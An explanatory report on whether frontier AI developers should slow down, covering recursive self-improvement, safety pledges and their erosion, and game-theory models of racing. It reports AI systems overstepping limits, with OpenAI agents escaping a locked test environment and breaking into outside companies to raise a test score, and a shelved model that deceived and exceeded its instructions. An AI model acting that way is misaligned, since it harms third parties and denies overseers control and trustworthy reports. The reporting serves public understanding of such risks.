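# Should AI development go at full speed when developers cannot be trusted to play fair?

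## What "full speed" means and who decides it

The debate over the speed of AI development is about whether leading companies should build stronger systems as fast as they can or hold back so that safety work can catch up. Much of the debate is about trust. Some people argue that a careful developer has to keep racing because rival companies and states will cheat on any restraint. Others share this suspicion but conclude that everybody should slow down, under outside checks.

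The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI some way behind. All five are American or American-owned. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, each strong enough to upset the economics of the business.

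The best Chinese models are often open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's estimate of the gap, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is a little longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi.

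These comparisons put the gap at three to four months, but they cover only models that outsiders can use. The American companies keep stronger models in house, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the gap to what they run internally is probably wider.

### The dangers that a delay is meant to reduce

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as by running scams or writing malicious software. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers misuse and loss of control separately, and the distinction matters for any argument about speed. A developer can limit misuse by screening customers and blocking dangerous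 requests, but neither measure helps if the model itself acts against human intentions. That can happen inside the company before any customer uses the model.

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extrapolates from this incident, arguing that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could have done catastrophic damage.

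### Recursive self-improvement

Speed became the issue this year because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs, so the next system arrives sooner or is more capable, and then takes over more of the work. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how fast the remaining bottlenecks tighten, such as chip supply, the time experiments take and the need for human judgement.

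OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the fullest public figures from inside a developer. It estimates how often coding agents completed tasks given to them by OpenAI's researchers without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Coding agents' estimated success rates vary widely by kind of work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that from August to mid-October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs a model and serves it to users. In October, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

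OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they chose to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not show that agents became twice as good. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about the main stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

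The best available estimate of the rate of progress, which a success rate on delegated tasks does not measure, comes from an outside study of a different company, Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On a benchmark measure, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. However, the estimate covers only one company and did not come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the case on trust.

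If the leaders improve twice as fast as before and their followers stay the same number of days behind, a 93-day lead represents as much added capability as a 186-day lead used to. Falling behind therefore matters more, and so does letting safety work lag by a month. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that OpenAI had described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

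### From full speed to a pause

In this report, full speed means building and releasing stronger AI as fast as money, chips and talent allow, with no delay for safety alone. A company is still going at full speed if it waits for a shipment of chips or spends three weeks fixing faults because customers would otherwise complain.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his version, companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

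A developer can also keep going but promise to stop if something specific happens. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would halt development if tests showed that a model had enough dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Whether development stops then depends on who runs the tests and where they set the threshold.

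A pause is a halt to training stronger models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 another group of experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. *Coordinated Pausing* instead uses conditions to determine when a pause should begin.

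A pause can cover only part of a developer's work. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that after the July break-ins, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, the company also ran no reinforcement learning (training by rewarded trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. Other training resumed earlier under tighter security.

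These options differ by degree. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 December. It can release the model that day, test it for 30 days and release it on 31 December, or test it for 90 days and release it on 1 March. Only the first is full speed in the strict sense, but hardly anyone would call the second a slowdown. If Moonshot AI kept its pace, 30 days of testing would use up about a third of a 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 90 days would use up nearly all of it.

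What the company does during those 90 days matters as much as the length of the delay. If its researchers use the unreleased model to build the next one, the public waits three months while the company's own progress hardly slows. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but a delay must also cover internal use to limit the pace of recursive self-improvement.

### Who decides, and who distrusts whom

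A company decides what it trains, when it starts using a new model in its own research, and when it sells access. It can act within a day, as OpenAI did in July, but it cannot bind its competitors.

A government can delay releases by companies on its own soil and negotiate with other governments. Washington was already making such decisions by the summer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) mentions suspended Anthropic models and a delayed rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

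The public decides through law, which is slower but harder to reverse than an official's order. At least three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier AI. In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked the court to require safeguards.

There are also different kinds of distrust, and people who argue about "bad faith" in AI often switch between them. Companies distrust each other because a developer that waits 90 days cannot know whether its competitors are waiting too. States also distrust each other. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering". It also reports that China's minister of state security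 warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so Beijing's public reply may not be its whole view.

Finally, the public has reasons to distrust developers as a group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public the most exposed to them. People who can reduce a danger have less incentive to do so when others will bear most of it. "Competitive dynamics", the risk that developers or states in a race release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity score. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion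 in losses) within five years if current practice continued. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these averaged opinions as measured frequencies.

"Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that employees of the leading developers published on 28 July 2026, addresses the first two kinds of distrust. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated research might carry AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the means of slowing down would exist before anyone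 needed them. The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

The question "Should AI development go at full speed?" can therefore have several answers at once. A company might be right both to refuse to stop alone and to lobby for a law that would stop it and its competitors together. A government can inspect laboratories at home even if it cannot see into foreign ones. A citizen who distrusts all the developers equally has no obvious reason to want any of them to win the race.

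### The dispute in 2026

The employees' statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins. In September Amodei published his essay, which proposed evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among democracies, then talks with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him within days. The White House refused to support a slowdown, though a White House accord on safeguards for AI companies also came in September. Amodei published a second essay in November, setting out legislation. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments would have to agree to any worldwide limit, also met.

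## What counts as bad faith, and how often AI developers break their word

People who predict that rivals will cheat on any restraint can use "cheating" to mean many kinds of behaviour, much of which involves no dishonesty.

Bad faith means making or using a promise, rule or claim without sincerely intending to honour it, or while hiding that lack of intent. A company acts in bad faith if it signs a safety pledge it never meant to keep, or if it meant the pledge at first, later abandoned it in private, and kept taking credit for it. A broken promise alone does not prove bad faith, because the definition depends on what the company intends and what it hides. Defection is a wider term that means failing, for any reason, to do one's part in a shared restraint.

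### Conduct that looks like bad faith

Suppose developers A and B agree to test each new model for 90 days before their own researchers may use it. B's researchers start using a new model after 40 days. B has broken the agreement, but A cannot tell why from the date alone.

B acted in bad faith if it signed with no intention of waiting, or if it is faking its test records. But B's engineers might have decided after 40 days that the model was harmless and told A so, which would be an honest disagreement about risk. Perhaps the two companies agreed only to "adequate testing", a vague promise that A took to mean 90 days. Or B might have announced a month earlier that it was leaving the agreement, in which case it did not deceive A.

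Developer C never signed anything. It releases models as fast as it can, hires away A's best engineers and charges half A's prices. This is hard competition, but it breaks no promise. C is also free-riding if it benefits from the others' caution (through fewer accidents, say, and so fewer angry legislators) without being cautious itself. Free-riding becomes bad faith if C signs the agreement for the publicity and carries on as before.

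Vague promises are the hardest to judge in practice. A company may write that it will pause "where necessary" because nobody yet knows which tests will prove reliable, or because it wants a way out, and readers can't tell which from the wording. When a company openly changes a rule, the timing matters. Changing it a year before it would bind gives others time to adjust, but a company that changes it in the week before a launch has hardly kept its word, even if it publishes the new text.

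### Frightened rivals and insincere ones

The motive matters because it determines the remedy. A frightened B, which cut its tests short only because it suspected A of doing the same, would go back to waiting if it knew for certain that A was waiting the full 90 days. An insincere B would still start after 40 days and gain 50 days on A with every model.

If B is frightened, A can reassure it by opening its records or by promising to wait as long as B does. If B is insincere, A's open records only help B see how far ahead it is getting. A then needs a way to constrain B, such as inspectors with access to B's computers or a fine that outweighs the value of the 50 days. If A mistakes a frightened rival for an insincere one and stops testing, B's fear comes true, while the opposite mistake leaves A waiting as B pulls ahead.

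Nobody can observe a company's intentions directly, but there is indirect evidence. It includes whether the company announced the change itself or somebody caught it, and whether the rule had started to work against the company's interests. It also includes what staff had told the people who relied on the promise, and whether the company has ever given up something valuable to keep its word.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

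Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a hard case. When the company published the first version in September 2023, no other developer had anything like it. The policy tied safeguards to capabilities. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft, or pause if it could not. As late as May 2025, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called this a "public commitment" to neither train nor deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

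Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, a footnote allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

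On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter future ones into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it would not commit to following alone. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors were lax to weaker ones that it tightens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a nonbinding "roadmap" of safety goals.

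Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The company's test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and Anthropic cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

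*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reason that bears most on trust. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected others to defect, before any of them had forced the choice on it, which by the test above is acting out of fear.

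In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, speaks for himself and presents it mainly as a way to fix a bad design. He argues that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that later prove expensive and nearly useless, and that staff then satisfy the letter of the rule and neglect its purpose. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He also writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although Anthropic's official text attributes the change to "a collective action problem". When a company and the main architect of its policy explain a broken promise differently, it is harder for outsiders to predict what would make the company keep the next one.

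Critics were angrier about how Anthropic's staff had earlier described the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", meaning that it would hold even if they later wanted to abandon it. When a sceptic complained that nobody could tell when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the sceptic had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger has since maintained that he claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

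Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he argues that people should answer for breaking promises, even ones they should never have made. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and credits the company with announcing the change before it would have had to break the rule. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression it was a binding pledge and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

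Anthropic's decision of February 2026 was not bad faith, because the company announced it and gave reasons. Its conduct over the previous two and a half years is more doubtful, because it benefited from a belief about its pledge that it did not correct. That was bad faith only if someone at Anthropic knew the pledge was softer than people thought and let them go on thinking otherwise. Habryka suspects this, since some of the employees concerned had drafted the policy. But people inside the company may simply have disagreed about what they had promised. Those who had relied on the pledge were no better off in either case, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is true.

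A smaller change looks worse because of its timing. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time, to the model Claude Opus 4. That same month, when it had to meet the level's security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state had compromised. The company explained in its change log that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little, which may well be right.

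### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. An appendix sets out what the company will do depending on its competitors. The appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own work? |
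|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
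| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation people worry about most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and only one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

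These conditions may matter soon, because METR's October estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is just short of the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold. However, Anthropic doesn't have to use METR's benchmark measure, and it also requires signs that the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. This is a serious weakness in any conditional commitment, because a promise to be careful if others are careful has little force when nobody can see what the others are doing.

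### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote its own exit in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that it may adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions:

1. It must first establish, rigorously, that the level of risk in the world really has changed.
2. It must admit in public that it is adjusting its requirements.
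3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level (presumably more protective than the rival's).

This isn't bad faith either, because OpenAI said publicly in advance what would free it from its commitment. The clause is also stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in one respect, because it takes effect only after a rival has released a system, which outsiders can usually see. Under the footnote, Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

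But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The third condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. If a rival released a model that gave anyone competent help with a biological weapon, a second such model would add little danger, because terrorists could already use the first. OpenAI could then truthfully say that loosening its own safeguards barely changed the overall risk, even though that risk had become very high. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standards of the others without anyone lying.

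### Scoring the promises

Two companies' policies are a narrow basis for judging a whole industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. (The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate agreement.) The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

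The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The 16 companies averaged 17% there, or eight points out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points, and the other 11 companies earned none.

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so their results do not mean that companies kept about half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it publicly to avoid helping thieves. Some of the signatories with zeros largely do not develop models, so the pledge hardly applied to them. The high scores are also hard to interpret. A company that was already testing its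 models before 2023 gets the point without having changed anything, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody can tell from public information how much the pledges changed what companies did. The White House had not set up any way to monitor compliance.

Silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when it comes to the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. A company that has published nothing has broken that promise. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). There is little sign that the number has changed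 since the first counts. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the figure of eight without one in the version they presented in June.

So 40% of the signatories failed to keep a promise that would have required little more than writing a document. That is defection, and it is fair to hold it against them, but it is less clear whether they acted in bad faith. A company may have signed for publicity with no plan to follow through, or it may have stopped trying to build frontier models and lost interest. The Chinese record is similarly ambiguous. Seventeen Chinese companies pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release, yet a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found published risk results from only three of thirteen developers. From published results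 alone, outsiders cannot tell a company that tests in private from one that does not test. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

The twelve frameworks that do exist also have problems. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded them for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose framework then still contained the promise to pause, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to immature science.

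These grades measure what companies have promised on paper, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be better or worse. A score of 18% means that a company promised little that an outsider could hold it to, not that it broke 82% of its promises. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as important as pausing development. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, as OpenAI does in its clause. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time, and that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

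A developer that has promised so little can behave badly without breaking its word. People who expect rivals to cheat on an agreement should perhaps worry more that the agreement will not commit those rivals to anything.

### When developers held back

There is also evidence of restraint. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. OpenAI had good reason to want to release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement over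 GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in safety might have held it back. And OpenAI confirmed the news only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Still, the episode counts against the idea that safety tests at frontier developers are only for show, because the company acted on an unwelcome test result.

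Anthropic then delayed a model too. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was using the time to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer if he was not satisfied by January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also called for legislation, so the delay supported a political campaign as well. But it was a real sacrifice, because six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model.

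In April, Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The November delay probably does not meet that condition. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which does not necessarily cover internal use. Still, no competitor had agreed to wait too, and Anthropic's own policy did not commit it to pausing alone.

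Anthropic has also met at least one of the non-binding goals that replaced the old promise. The goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports finishing in October 2026. Because it set the target and judged the result itself, this is modest evidence that it takes the goals seriously.

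In the last case, two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, published a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods.

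Each company withheld the details of a spectacular breakthrough, though companies in this field normally advertise theirs. This was easy to do, however, because neither lost ground to the other by keeping the secret, the government was involved throughout, and nothing in the statement commits them to slowing down. The case is more useful as a warning about the scores above, since an outsider who gave points only for published documents would mark both companies down for withholding information, even though they had a good reason.

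### How much of the premise holds

Someone who says that AI developers act in bad faith may mean that they lie, that they abandon promises once these become burdensome, or that outsiders cannot tell whether they are keeping their promises. There is little evidence of lying. None of these cases includes proof that a frontier developer signed a safety pledge it never meant to keep. The closest case is the impression that Anthropic's staff gave of their promise to pause, and they may have believed what they said. But a competent liar leaves little proof, and examining public pledges is unlikely to reveal covert conduct such as copying models or smuggling chips. Companies' pledges also don't show how often states violate treaties.

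There is much better evidence that developers abandon burdensome promises, or avoid making them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any rival had forced it to, OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its requirements, and eight signatories in Seoul did not produce a document. This is enough to begin the argument for full speed, because if developer A waits and developer B does not, A is waiting alone whether B lied or backed out later.

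But A may be able to reassure a rival that races because it fears being the only one to hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tied their standards to what their competitors do. A company might do this out of that fear, or because it wants an excuse. The way to find out which is to let each company see what the others are doing, and at present they mostly cannot. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had pledged, and Anthropic expects that it will often not know whether its own conditions apply. Without this information, developers could keep racing even if all of them were sincere.

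The White House and Seoul pledges also carried no penalties. The companies' record on them is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises, but it is weak evidence that the same companies would cheat under rules with inspectors and fines.

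## How distrust pushes developers to cut safety

A careful developer may start racing on only a moderate suspicion that its rivals will cheat. Researchers can calculate how much suspicion is enough using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back for safety or to race, without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

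| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain. A would restrain if it were certain that B would, because 4 is better than 3, and would race if it were certain that B would race, because 2 is better than 0. Both restraining and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

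A usually has to guess whether B will hold back. Let p be the chance that it does. If A holds back, it gets 4 if B does too and 0 if B races, an average of 4p. If A races, it gets 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better for A only if p is greater than 2/3. If A gives B a 60% chance of holding back, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. So A races, even though it thinks B will probably hold back and A's best outcome is for both to do so.

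If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would capture the whole market, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is always more than the 4p from restraint. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, A would race to get 5 instead of 4. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, and A will restrain only if something changes the payoffs, such as a heavy fine or inspections that catch cheating early.

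In these terms, a frightened rival gets a payoff of 3 from racing alone, and an insincere one gets 5. Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is insincere. If a frightened B were sure to hold back, the chance that B holds back would be 75%, and A would hold back too. But a frightened B has doubts about A. If those doubts make it race one time in five, the chance that B holds back falls to 60% (0.75 × 0.8), and A races. Both developers can end up racing this way even if neither is insincere.

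The pressure to cut safety grows with the number of rivals. Each of the five leading American developers has four rivals among the others. Suppose A benefits from restraint only if all four rivals also restrain themselves, and A gives each of them, independently, a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all four do is then 66%, just short of the two-thirds that A needs.

Political scientists have long applied similar reasoning to states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Robert Jervis's 1978 account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and all of them become less secure.

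### Which game AI development resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think the dangers are so great that each state would rather hold back along with its rival than race alone. People who say that developers have no choice but to race usually have a different game in mind, the prisoner's dilemma.

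A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how risky superintelligence must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A can either build superintelligence alone or hold back too, for a payoff of zero. If A builds it, either the system escapes control and ruins everyone, which the post calls doom, or A wins the prize. A would then rather hold back if the chance of doom times its harm is greater than the chance of success times the value of the prize. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must exceed 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equally large. Below the threshold, A would rather build, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

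The worse it would be to lose to B, the more A has to trust B before restraining, though the threshold stays the same because in that comparison B is holding back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to B is as bad as winning is good, the post's model implies that A should restrain once it thinks B is 44% likely to restrain. If losing is three times as bad, A has to think it 62% likely.

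Leaders may not weigh the outcomes like this. A commenter on the post points out that getting superintelligence soon could let someone in power live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a person might accept a high chance of doom to get it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It argues that if a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, the risk appears in all their payoffs and cancels out of the decision to wait, however terrible the catastrophe. The paper and the forum post seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about what A's restraint achieves. If B will race anyway and doom is just as likely whether or not A joins in, A can ignore the danger when choosing, but not if A's restraint would make doom less likely. One developer's restraint lowers the risk for everyone if the others are already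 holding back, but it may do very little if four of them are racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of the lead to the calculation. (Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter.) In the paper's model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If it would be less bad and the states are nearly level, both race, because each fears that the other will get there first. Between these cases, the result can be an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing is attractive over a wider range of conditions when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when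 there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

The answer therefore depends on the size of the risk, how much the winner gains, and whether holding back reduces the danger. The same companies may be playing different games at once. No single product launch is likely to end the world, and being first to market can be worth a lot, so competition over the next release looks like a prisoner's dilemma. The race to superintelligence looks more like an assurance game to anyone who takes the danger seriously. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, according to the forum post. But a competitor that puts the chance at one in a thousand is in a prisoner's dilemma unless it considers a catastrophe about a thousand times as bad as winning is good. One such competitor can be enough to make the others race.

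### How fear of losing lowers the leader's safety

Developers choose how much safety work to do, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gives the standard model of this choice. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

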